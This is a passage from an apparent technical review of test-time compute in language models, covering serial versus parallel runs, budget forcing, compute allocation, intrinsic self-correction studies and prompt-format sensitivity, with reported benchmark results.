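McFadyen and colleagues measured the same trade-off on much newer models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). All of them ran in a ReAct scaffold, a simple loop in which the model reasons, calls a tool and reads the result. On the two question-and-answer benchmarks, HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, the only tool was one for submitting answers. Whenever the context passed 130,000 tokens, the model's own summary replaced the earlier turns, so a run could continue far beyond the model's normal context length.

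Each task had five runs per condition, and each run could submit up to 999 answers. In one condition, the model received only a message that its answer "has been saved". In the other, an oracle told it whether the answer was correct (on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. In either condition, a run also ended if a second model judged three or more submissions in a row to be equivalent.

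The benefit of feedback varied widely across benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, submissions after the first added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. The study found no significant effect of feedback on eventual success for FrontierMath, TerminalBench and HealthBench (medical conversations). These results count a task as solved if any submission was correct. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the no-feedback scores on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, but not on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept a correct answer once they had it.

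McFadyen and colleagues reanalysed these runs to compare serial and parallel use, setting one run of up to B tokens against ten runs cut off at B/10 tokens each. They counted a task as solved if any run submitted a correct answer within its token limit. The table gives averages over the six models. The last column is the total budget at which ten runs began to outperform one.

| Benchmark | Total budget | One run | Ten runs | Crossover |
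|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10M | 0.501 | 0.784 | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5M | 0.417 | 0.606 | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 10M | 0.657 | 0.720 | 5M–10M |
| FrontierMath | 10M | 0.625 | 0.653 | 9M–10M |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30M | 0.673 | 0.701 | 23M–30M |

Each attempt needs roughly a tenth of the crossover budget before extra attempts are worthwhile. That is about 2,000 tokens for a medical answer, 22,000 for an exam question, and between two and three million for a software issue. Below the crossover, splitting the budget lowers the score.

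Even at the full budget, some models scored lower with ten runs than with one. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 solved fewer FrontierMath problems, and Opus 4.6 also did worse on TerminalBench. The FrontierMath set has only twelve problems, so a single problem can change which strategy scores higher.

Newer models generally gained less from splitting. The trend was clearest on TerminalBench, where the rank correlation between release date and gain was −0.73, meaning that the newer model gained less in 13 of the 15 possible pairs among the six models. A correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The correlation was negative on all five benchmarks, but these results are not independent because they come from the same six models. Newer models also solve more tasks in a single run, which leaves them less to gain.

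The ten-run scores are pass@10, but a user without an answer key has to pick one attempt. On Humanity's Last Exam, a random pick would on average score the same as a single run of 500,000 tokens. That score cannot exceed the 0.417 of a run ten times as long, because a run never loses credit under this scoring. If the shorter run scored 0.35, for example, a selector would have to close 26% of the gap between a random pick and a perfect one to match the long run. Voting closed 17% of the corresponding gap in the experiment by Hariri and colleagues, though on a different benchmark. McFadyen and colleagues did not use a selector in their main comparison, but they mention a small pilot in which a language model picked the best submission and recovered much of the credit lost under stricter scoring on some benchmarks.

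The single runs also rarely used their full budget. Without feedback, 98.1% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam ended because the model kept repeating an answer, and only 1.9% ran out of tokens. Ten runs could therefore use tokens that one run had left unused. Part of the gain from 0.417 to 0.606 probably comes from using more tokens, even though the two options had the same cap.

Errors by the grading model may account for some of the gain on HealthBench. The study split HealthBench's continuous scores into successes and failures at the median, 0.38. In a check against two stronger judges, 17% of the scores were more than 0.2 too high and 18% were more than 0.2 too low. Because one success in ten attempts is enough, making ten attempts gives more chances for a grading error to turn a failure into a success. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out, but that applies to averages.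 Humanity's Last Exam does not have this problem, since the grader accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers.

### Controlling how long a model reasons

The user can influence how much the model writes within a single attempt. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for this called budget forcing. Reasoning models write a special token when they finish thinking. To shorten the reasoning, the software inserts this token when the reasoning reaches a set limit, and the model gives its best answer so far. To lengthen it, the software blocks the token and adds the word "Wait", after which the model usually starts to check its work.

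"s1: Simple test-time scaling" tests budget forcing, in which software blocks a model's attempts to end its reasoning, on a version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct fine-tuned on 1,000 worked examples. Budget forcing raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 50.0% to 56.7%, or two more problems out of 30. Scores also rose from 56.6% to 59.6% on GPQA Diamond and from 92.6% to 93.0% on MATH. The improvement on AIME levelled off after the software had blocked six attempts to stop, and too much forcing could send the model into repetitive loops.

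Muennighoff and colleagues also report that majority voting could not match their model. But they ran the vote on the Qwen model before fine-tuning, so the two results differ in model weights as well as inference strategy.

Later results for forced continuation are modest. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) tested it on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with a limit of 8,192 tokens. Adding "Wait" once raised the score from 44.9% to 45.6% on AIME 2024 and from 89.4% to 90.3% on MATH, but left it at 35.8% on AIME 2025. A learned continuation token did better on easier problems, scoring 92.6% on MATH and raising the GSM8K score from 88.6% to 94.6%, but it barely helped on AIME 2025.

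Training can determine whether longer reasoning helps a model at all. *Budget Internalization* (2026) studied reinforcement learning under a fixed token limit, which improves accuracy within that limit but reduces the gains from longer reasoning. Adding "Wait" made the trained model generate more tokens but did not restore those gains. If such a model's accuracy stays flat as its reasoning gets longer, that is weak evidence of how it would have performed with different training, but a user who cannot change the weights has to find another use for the tokens.

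### When longer reasoning lowers the score

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) built tasks on which models become less accurate as they reason longer. It counted a decline only if accuracy changed by more than two points and the confidence intervals did not overlap. Accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic benchmarks, so the effect depends on the kind of task. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that more reasoning did not help, and sometimes hurt, on questions that depend mainly on knowing facts. Although reasoning can help a model combine facts, it cannot supply facts the model never learned.

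*The Virtues of Brevity* (2025) sampled several answers to each question without controlling their length, then submitted the shortest. This did at least as well as a majority vote. It also uses less compute, because when all the samples run at once, the software can stop the rest as soon as one finishes.

Even if longer answers are wrong more often, their length may not be the cause. A model that gets stuck writes more, so getting stuck can explain both the length and the error. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes earlier research in which the extra length came mostly from the model revising itself, and the number of "Wait"s rose in proportion to the length. Cutting off such an answer saves tokens but may not make it correct. Only experiments that control the length, as budget forcing does, can test whether length itself causes errors.

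### Moving compute between questions

When a token limit applies to each question separately, tokens saved on an easy question cannot be used on a hard one. A limit on the total for a set of questions also lets the user decide how many tokens each one gets.

Suppose a perfect checker is available and each independent attempt at a question is correct with probability p. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so one more attempt adds p(1 − p)^k to the expected score. For a given k, this gain is largest at p = 1/(k + 1), so the first retry helps most on questions that the model gets right half the time, and the tenth attempt helps most on those it gets right a tenth of the time. Another attempt adds little on very easy questions, because the model has probably already answered them correctly, or on nearly impossible ones, because it will probably fail again. Bae (2026), in *When Does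 Reallocating a Sampling Budget Pay?*, also notes that the value of another attempt peaks at intermediate difficulty when answers are either right or wrong.

If twelve attempts are split evenly among three questions with success rates of 90%, 30% and 1%, the average score is 60.0%. The best split gives the questions two, ten and zero attempts respectively, which raises the average to 65.4%. This gain requires knowing the success rates and being willing to abandon the third question.

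*Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) found that on MATH, with an average of 1.5 units of compute per question, the ideal allocation gave one unit to nearly all the easy questions and four or eight units to about 10–15% of the questions of middle and upper-middle difficulty. A small trained predictor closely reproduced this pattern.

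Several methods estimate difficulty more cheaply than with 2,048 samples. Huang and colleagues trained a small network to predict, from the question alone, how accurate each strategy would be. Their system then picks the strategy s with the highest value of

accuracy(s) − λ₁ · tokens(s) − λ₂ · waiting time(s),

where λ₁ and λ₂ express how much the user minds each cost. On mathematics problems, it gave better accuracy for its cost than any fixed strategy, though its token count omits the verifier. It often chose beam search when compute was cheap and switched to lighter methods as the penalties rose. The predictor also needed training data from many repeated runs of every strategy.

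*Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) describes a two-phase method that uses disagreement among a model's answers, measured by entropy, to decide where further samples should go. It needs no trained predictor and keeps to a fixed total, whereas methods that simply stop early on easy questions use an amount of compute that can't be known in advance. But disagreement is an imperfect guide, because a model that always makes the same mistake gives answers that agree.

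Models do not yet make these decisions well by themselves, so software outside the model still has to ration the tokens. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) gave several open and frontier reasoning models an exam with a single token budget for all the questions, which differed in difficulty and point value. The models mostly worked through the questions in order, used too many tokens on the early ones and ignored the point values. When told to plan first, they spread their tokens more evenly but still did not favour the questions that were worth more or that suited them better.

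## Self-correction without outside feedback

A model can also use its compute budget to reread and rewrite its own answer. In intrinsic self-correction, it does this without outside information about whether the answer was right. In the second round, it sees only the question, its earlier text and an instruction to check or improve that text.

Several methods that use outside feedback are also called self-correction. A model that runs its program and reads the error message gets information it did not have when it wrote the code, as does a model that looks up a fact. An oracle provides even more information, and Reflexion's early gains depended on one.

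### The Self-Refine loop

In the loop that Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, proposed, a single model does all the work under three different prompts.

1. The model writes a first answer.
2. A second prompt has it criticise that answer. The examples in this prompt show feedback that points to a particular phrase and proposes a particular change.
3. A third prompt has it rewrite the answer in light of all the earlier drafts and criticisms.
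4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the model finds nothing more to improve, or for at most four rounds. The last draft is the answer.

The loop improved GPT-4's results on most of seven tasks.

| Task | Single answer | Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue responses | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Sentiment reversal | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Constrained generation | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Code readability | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Acronyms | 30.4 | 56.0 |
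| Code optimisation | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| School mathematics | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The scores measure different things on different tasks. For dialogue, sentiment and acronyms, they measure how often judges preferred each version. In constrained generation, the model must write text that includes 20 to 30 given words.

Mathematics scores barely improved for any of the three models tested. ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was "everything looks good" 94% of the time. When an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, the gain rose to more than five points. Madaan and colleagues read 35 cases from mathematics and code optimisation in which self-correction had failed. The feedback put the error in the wrong place in 33% of them and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%. In the remaining 6%, the feedback was good but the model applied it badly.

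People preferred ChatGPT's refined output to all four independent samples shown beside it, so even a perfect selector could not have picked a sample they liked better. But three rounds of refinement take seven calls, with a longer input each time, so the samples used less compute.

### The 2023 test on reasoning

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested revision on three datasets where earlier papers had reported large gains. They used 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, 1,221 multiple-choice questions from CommonSenseQA and 100 HotpotQA questions, which the models had to answer from memory. They gave GPT-3.5 every question but, to save money, gave the other models only 200 randomly chosen questions from each of the two larger sets. Each round of revision took two calls to the model, one to review the previous answer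 and one to answer the question again.

| Model | Dataset | First answer | One round | Two rounds | With an oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
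| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% | – |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0% | 81.5% | 83.0% | – |
| Llama 2 70B | GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | – |
| Llama 2 70B | CommonSenseQA | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% | – |

Without an oracle, revision never raised a score. For the last column, the experimenters used an oracle to stop revision as soon as an answer was correct, as the earlier papers had done, so the model revised only wrong answers and could not change a correct one.

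On multiple-choice questions, that is a large advantage. CommonSenseQA offers five options, so guessing at random among the untried ones would correct half of the wrong answers within two rounds (1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3). This would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%. With the oracle it scored 89.7%, so elimination could account for most of the gain.

Without the oracle, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on about three quarters of the GSM8K problems. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one than the reverse. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

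The size of the loss depended on the wording of the review prompt. GPT-4-Turbo, when asked to verify its answer and explain, scored 91.0% on GSM8K after each round of review, compared with 91.5% at first. That difference is one question in 200, so the result is stronger evidence that review didn't help this model than that it hurt. Llama 2 lost at least four points under every prompt.

Huang and colleagues compared voting with multi-agent debate rather than with a single model revising its own work. Three copies of GPT-3.5 answered the GSM8K problems and then debated for two rounds. After the first round, with six responses for each method, debate scored 83.2% and voting 85.3%. After the second, with nine responses each, debate scored 83.0% and voting 88.2%. Matching the methods by number of responses favours debate, because it ignores the compute the agents use to read each other's answers.

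Their figures also allow a rough comparison within GPT-3.5. One round of revision, which takes three calls, scored 75.1%, while a vote over three answers scored 82.5%. The vote used an earlier version of the model, but the two versions scored within a point of each other on single answers.

Self-Refine's large gain on constrained generation had a different cause. The first prompt did not make clear that the text had to include all the given words, so the model left some out and the feedback round identified them. When Huang and colleagues reran the task with GPT-3.5, refinement raised coverage from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they told the model from the start to include every word, coverage was 81.8% with one call and fell to 75.1% after refinement.

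### When revision helps

The calculation for debating agents also applies when one model revises its own answers. Repeating it over many rounds shows where accuracy settles. Let a be the share of correct answers before a round. Suppose a correct answer stays correct with probability c, and a wrong one becomes correct with probability w. After the round, the share of correct answers is

a′ = ca + w(1 − a).

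Accuracy stops changing when a′ equals a, which happens at

a* = w / (1 − c + w).

Subtracting a* from a′ gives a′ − a* = (c − w)(a − a*), so each round multiplies the distance from a* by c − w. If w < c < 1, accuracy moves toward a* from either side without overshooting.

If each round of revision preserves 95% of correct answers (c = 0.95) and fixes 10% of wrong ones (w = 0.10), accuracy approaches 0.10/0.15, or 67%. Revision therefore hurts a model that starts above that level and helps one that starts below it. A model that starts at 75% falls to 73.8% after one round and about 70% after five, while one that starts at 50% rises to 52.5% after one round and about 59% after five.

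A strong model gains from self-correction only if it rarely changes correct answers to wrong ones. A model that starts at 95% accuracy and fixes a tenth of its errors must keep about 99.5% of its correct answers to break even. If the chance that a correct draft stays correct (c) equals the chance that a wrong draft is corrected (w), the model might as well have answered afresh.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same equation and tested it. They estimated c and w from a single round and used them to predict accuracy in later rounds. Their experiments covered eight models, from Llama-3-8B to GPT-4 Turbo, and eight datasets. Over five rounds, the measured accuracy stayed close to the predicted curve and approached the limit without passing it. They also set the share of correct first answers for Llama-3-8B to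 values between 0% and 100%, and its accuracy ended up at about the same level each time.

For a single question, the equation is exact if the model sees only its latest answer and c and w depend only on whether that answer is right. For a whole dataset, it is an approximation because the questions that remain wrong tend to be harder. Suppose a model starts at 50% accuracy on each of two equal groups of questions and never changes a correct answer to a wrong one. In each round, it fixes 40% of the errors in the first group and none in the second. The first round gives w = 0.2 and c = 1, so the equation predicts a limit of 100%, but accuracy levels off at 75%. Yang and colleagues found that c and w stayed nearly constant for Llama-3-8B, though they call for more tests on tasks with many reasoning steps.

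The equation also covers revision with an oracle. If the oracle protects every correct answer, c is 1, and accuracy after t rounds is

1 − (1 − w)^t · (1 − a₀),

where a₀ is the accuracy of the first answers. This resembles the formula for pass@k, with w in place of the success rate of a fresh attempt. So even with an oracle, revision beats independent sampling only if the model fixes a wrong answer more often than it would solve the same question from scratch. Yang and colleagues did not test this. They sampled five responses to each question but averaged their accuracy instead of taking a vote.

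### Neutral prompts and zero temperature

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, blame the earlier failures on the test conditions. One of Huang and colleagues' prompts told the model to "find problems" with its answer, which suggests that there are some. Liu and colleagues instead asked the model to verify whether the response gave the most appropriate answer. They also set the temperature to zero. In their account, the model makes a yes-or-no choice when it judges its own answer, and a higher temperature makes it pick the less likely option more often.

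Under these conditions, average accuracy rose for all four models they tested.

| Model | First answer | "Find problems" prompts | Neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.84% | 69.07% | 75.93% |
| GPT-4 | 89.09% | 80.52% | 89.65% |
| Mistral 7B | 55.15% | 55.97% | 56.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.79% | 62.10% | 74.76% |

Neutral wording avoided losses of 6 to 12 points for three of the models but improved on their first answers by only about a point. It probably works mostly by raising c in the equation. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 went from 75.92% to 76.00%, or one more correct answer out of 1,221 questions.

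Temperature explains less of the variation in self-correction results than the prompts do. Revision hurt GPT-3.5's performance more as the temperature rose, but temperature made little difference for GPT-4. Huang and colleagues had already tested GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 at zero temperature, and neither improved after revision.

The Qwen2.5 models gained more, with average accuracy rising from 81.6% to 85.9% for the 7B model and from 73.7% to 85.4% for the 14B model. However, the 14B model's first answers on GSM8K were right only 74.5% of the time, compared with 85.2% for the 3B model. A larger model rarely does that much worse than a smaller one on easy mathematics, so the second round may have fixed something other than the reasoning, such as the answers' format.

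Liu and colleagues see revision as another form of chain of thought, and one of their comparisons suggests that it can take more compute to reach the same accuracy as a single chain-of-thought answer. When GPT-3.5 answered CommonSenseQA questions without reasoning and then reviewed its answers with reasons, its score rose from 75.35% to 75.92%. A single answer with a chain of thought also scored 75.92%. The paper's main results compare three calls with one and don't include a vote over three samples. A fair vote would need a temperature above zero, because samples drawn at zero would be nearly identical.

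### Training a model to correct itself

If models cannot tell when to change an answer, training might teach them. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) started from Gemini 1.5 Flash. When they asked it to correct its answers to 500 MATH problems, its accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%. It kept 70% of its correct answers and fixed 10% of its wrong ones. With Self-Refine prompts, its accuracy fell by only one percentage point.

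They first fine-tuned the model on examples of successful corrections. After this training, its second attempt scored at most 1.8 points higher than its first. Some versions learned to leave their answers almost unchanged. Others got better at correcting the original model's mistakes, but they now made different mistakes themselves.

Their own method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning on the model's current answers and has two stages. The first rewards correct second attempts while keeping the first attempts close to those of the original model. This stops the model from simply improving its first answer and then repeating it. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second,

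α(r₂ − r₁),

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive constant. Fixing an answer earns the bonus, spoiling one costs the same amount, and leaving it as it was changes nothing.

After this training, accuracy on MATH rose from 60.0% on the first attempt to 64.4% on the second. The second attempt corrected 29 wrong answers and made seven correct ones wrong. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, a version trained from Gemini 1.0 Pro rose from 52.4% to 64.6% without access to test results. A model trained to answer only once, which is the fairest single-attempt comparison, scored 61.8% on MATH, so the second attempt adds 2.6 points for roughly twice the compute.

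Kumar and colleagues also compared revision with independent sampling at an equal number of answers. With 32 answers per problem, voting over independent samples improved accuracy by 7.4 points, while sampling 16 answers, correcting each one once and then voting improved it by 10.5. The correction method used slightly more tokens because the model also had to read the 16 drafts. The advantage also depended on further training, so a user of the original Gemini could not have obtained it by changing the inference strategy. The same limitation applies to the revision model that Snell and colleagues fine-tuned.

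Reasoning models often correct an earlier step within a single chain of thought. This is also intrinsic self-correction, but the equation does not apply directly because the model has not yet committed to an answer that it could change from right to wrong.

It is hard to measure how much this backtracking contributes. Forcing a model to continue with "Wait" brought only modest gains, and when longer reasoning helps, it includes much besides corrections. To isolate the effect of backtracking, an experimenter would have to suppress it and let the model use the saved tokens for something else.

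### Which tasks gain from revision

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz et al., June 2026) reported results for newer models on a wider range of tasks. The tasks were three word games, multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the difficult reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), and SAT, in which the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause of a logical formula. Apart from the games, revision raised accuracy in 18 of 20 combinations of model and question set.

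The table shows two of the five models tested. The shares of answers kept and fixed are calculated from the published counts of changed answers. The limit is calculated as if both shares stayed constant in later rounds.

| Model | Questions | First answer | Revised | Correct kept (c) | Wrong fixed (w) | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | SAT | 78.6% | 92.7% | 99.5% | 68% | 99% |
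| DeepSeek V3.1 | BBEH, open answers | 35.3% | 47.0% | 93% | 22% | 76% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | BBEH, multiple choice | 39.0% | 42.8% | 92% | 11% | 58% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Humanity's Last Exam | 13.5% | 20.0% | 37% | 17% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | SAT | 97.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | BBEH, open answers | 80.9% | 82.3% | 99.5% | 9% | 95% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | BBEH, multiple choice | 84.0% | 85.1% | 97% | 25% | 88% |
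| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 34.2% | 35.4% | 73% | 16% | 37% |

On SAT problems, a model can check a proposed solution clause by clause, and it almost never changes a correct solution to a wrong one. On Humanity's Last Exam, DeepSeek abandoned most of its correct answers, many of which were probably guesses. Its score still rose because 86.5% of its first answers were wrong, so it could correct far more answers than it could lose. This may explain part of the contrast with the 2023 results on GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, where models' initial accuracy was between 62% and 96% and more correct answers could be lost.

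Within BBEH, revision helped most on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Across its 23 tasks, the average gain had a rank correlation of 0.65 with how easy an answer is to verify and 0.54 with how much reasoning it needs, both as rated by two language models. Zebra puzzles, which are logic puzzles with explicit clues, gained 16.2 points, while movie recommendation lost 4.3. Results on the word games were weaker, with a statistically significant gain in five of 15 cases. In Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced 98.7% of its clues when asked to reconsider them, and its score fell from 0.990 to 0.889.

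Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with independent samples given the same compute. Revision took two or three calls, the baseline took one, and they leave sampling and voting to future work. Their prompts also differ between calls. The first prompt for the open BBEH questions asks for a short, exact answer, while the later ones ask the model to examine its reasoning. On SAT, only the second prompt tells the model to go through the clauses one by one. Some of the gain may therefore come from reasoning that a better first prompt would have produced.

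For SAT, a small program can check each attempt. If each sampled answer is as accurate as the single answer that was measured, two independent attempts checked this way would solve at most 94.1% of the formulas with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 95.4% with DeepSeek, and fewer if some formulas are harder than others. Revision reached 93.6% and 92.7% without the program. With Mistral Large, revision reached 65.0%, compared with at most 57.3% for two independent attempts, although the revision call may have used more tokens than a second fresh attempt.

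Evidence about the strongest models is limited. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which Google retired while the study was still running, gained one to three points when given two or three times as many calls. Stav and colleagues suggest that a model that already corrects itself while reasoning benefits less from a separate revision. For such models, a neutral request to check an answer seems unlikely to do much harm and can help when the answer is easy to verify. But none of these studies shows that checking beats a vote that uses the same number of tokens, unless the model was trained to revise.

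## Prompt wording and format at equal token cost

Rewording a question changes the model's input, as revision does by adding an earlier answer, but rewording need not add tokens. Replacing prompt x with x′ replaces the distribution p(y | x) with p(y | x′), and nothing in the model's design guarantees that the two match, even when the prompts mean the same thing. Here is one question in two formats that differ only in separators and capitals.

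| Format | Text the model receives |
|---|---|
| 1 | Question: Which gas do plants absorb? A. Oxygen B. Carbon dioxide Answer: |
| 2 | QUESTION:: Which gas do plants absorb? A) Oxygen B) Carbon dioxide ANSWER:: |

The templates in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) differ in just these ways. The model reads different tokens in each case, so it computes different internal states. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) examines why the difference does not fade as the model processes the text layer by layer. To a first approximation, the log-probability of an answer token changes by at most

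‖g‖ · ‖Δh‖,

where Δh is the difference between the two internal states at a given layer, and g measures how strongly the log-probability responds to that state. In later layers g shrinks but Δh grows, so the bound stays well above zero. This leaves room for a difference without proving that there is one.

Under greedy decoding, a small shift in probability changes the answer only when two answers are nearly tied. If format 1 gives the right answer a probability of 52% and the wrong one 48%, and format 2 reverses them, the output changes from right to wrong. The average score on a benchmark hardly changes when such flips go both ways, but it changes a lot when a format pushes the model toward the same answer on many questions.

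### Separators and capitals in older models

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) built a tool called FormatSpread to measure these effects. It generates prompt formats from a small grammar in which each field has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and the text itself. The grammar varies the capitalization, separators, spacing and option numbering but keeps the words the same.

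Testing 320 prompt formats on 1,000 questions each would take 320,000 evaluations. FormatSpread used 40,000, with a multi-armed bandit algorithm choosing which formats to test.

1. Draw a random sample of formats from the grammar.
2. For each format, keep a probability distribution over its accuracy, based on the results so far.
3. Draw one value from each distribution and test the format with the highest value on a small batch of new questions.
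4. Update that format's distribution, and repeat until half the budget is gone.
5. Use the other half to look for the worst format in the same way.

The experiments covered 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with three sizes of Llama 2, two Falcon models and GPT-3.5. With ten formats per task, the median gap between the best and worst was 7.5 points. With 320 formats, the median gap was 17.1 points for Llama 2 70B, with a maximum of 87.6, and 6.4 points for GPT-3.5, with a maximum of 56.2. In a task that involved identifying which of four kinds of stereotype a passage contained, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the format with colons probably biased the model toward a label that was rarely correct.

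Some of the typical gap between the best and worst prompt formats is due to chance. Suppose ten formats are equally good, but for any two of them, one is right and the other wrong on a fifth of the questions. On a 1,000-question test, the best format would beat the worst by about three percentage points on average.

A format that suited one model often did not suit another. When either Llama 2 13B or Llama 2 70B led the other by at least two points under one format, a different format put the other model ahead by at least two points 14% of the time. Good formats were also hard to find by making small changes one at a time. When a format was changed twice, accuracy rose both times or fell both times in about a third of cases, the same rate as if the scores before, between and after the changes were in random order.

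### Paraphrases and the order of examples

Rewording an instruction can matter as much as reformatting it. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews two 2024 studies of rewording. Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrasing the instructions changed both the models' scores and their ranking. Cao and colleagues found that Llama-2-70B-chat scored 45 points higher with its best prompt than with its worst. The larger Llama 2 chat models scored higher on average, but their scores varied no less across prompts, with a standard deviation of 13.3 points at 7B and 15.6 at 70B.

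Reordering the worked examples in a prompt barely changes the token count, because the examples stay the same. Eight examples can be arranged in 40,320 orders. According to *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), Lu and colleagues found in 2022 that order alone could change accuracy substantially, and that the best order for one model often did not carry over to another. Later work found that order mattered much less when models that can read long prompts were given hundreds of examples.

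Many studies compare prompts that use different numbers of tokens. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) uses five variants of each reasoning prompt. One asks the model to think step by step and allows 256 tokens for the reply, another adds three worked examples, and the baseline asks only for a letter. Gaps between these variants therefore can't be attributed to wording alone.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

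The older studies often used scoring methods that can overstate how much a model's answers change with the prompt. Rigid matching compares the output with an expected string, so it may reject "The answer is (B)" when that string is "B". Likelihood scoring doesn't have the model write anything. It selects the permitted answer with the highest probability, even if the model would have begun its reply with some other word. Sclar and colleagues used likelihood scoring for most of their results and matched the start of the output for GPT-3.5.

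Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. They scored the answers with the usual methods, then had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether each written answer matched the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy under likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. Using the judge also made the ranking of the four open models more consistent across templates, raising the average rank correlation from 0.30 to 0.92.

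A careful rule-based scorer can do as well as a judge. On MATH, software that recognises equivalent expressions already gave stable scores and rankings.

The scoring method may not explain all of the older results, because Hua and colleagues tested newer, instruction-tuned models and did not rescore the Llama 2 and Falcon outputs. But it accounts for most of the variation in their own comparison, since the same models looked highly sensitive under likelihood scoring and steady when the judge scored them.

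Results on individual questions can change with the template even when average accuracy stays steady. Human annotators checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. All 12 templates gave the same result, right or wrong, on 86% of the questions from ARC, 68% from MATH and 52% from GPQA Diamond. The models used greedy decoding, so the templates probably caused nearly all of these changes. Rewording the prompt is therefore another way to get varied attempts for a vote or a verifier, although Hua and colleagues did not test whether it works better than ordinary sampling.

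The judge model also has a prompt, and *JudgeSense* (2026) argues that its stability needs measuring. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two equivalent judging prompts favoured the same response on eight of ten questions with GPT-4o-mini and seven of ten with GPT-4.1-mini. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) found that minor wording changes could shift a judge's agreement score by one to five points. Checking an answer against a known solution is easier than either of these judging tasks, and Hua and colleagues' ARC results stayed nearly the same when they replaced their judge with GPT-4o-mini.

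### Tests on newer models

None of the seven models in that study was a reasoning model. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested whether reasoning models are as sensitive by giving eight models questions from the American law school admission test under three prompts. One prompt described an expert tutor and a method for eliminating answers, while another called for only a letter as the answer, so the prompts differed in more than wording. The test is also a weak check of sensitivity because a model can score perfectly on it, and no prompt can raise a perfect score.

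Prompts may matter most on tasks that a model can do only some of the time. In *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026), GPT-3.5 Turbo was off by more than 20% in at least 90% of cases with every format. Format mattered most for Gemini 2.5 Pro and less for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same change improved one model's results and worsened the other's. The test had only 50 cases, all on one small electrical network.

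Prompt changes can still have large effects in recent models. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested models on legal classification tasks using a standard prompt with worked examples. GPT-5.4 scored between 36% and 67% on five of the tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored at least 87% on all five. On one task, a simpler prompt without examples raised GPT-5.4's score to 93% (143 of 154).

### Searching for a better prompt

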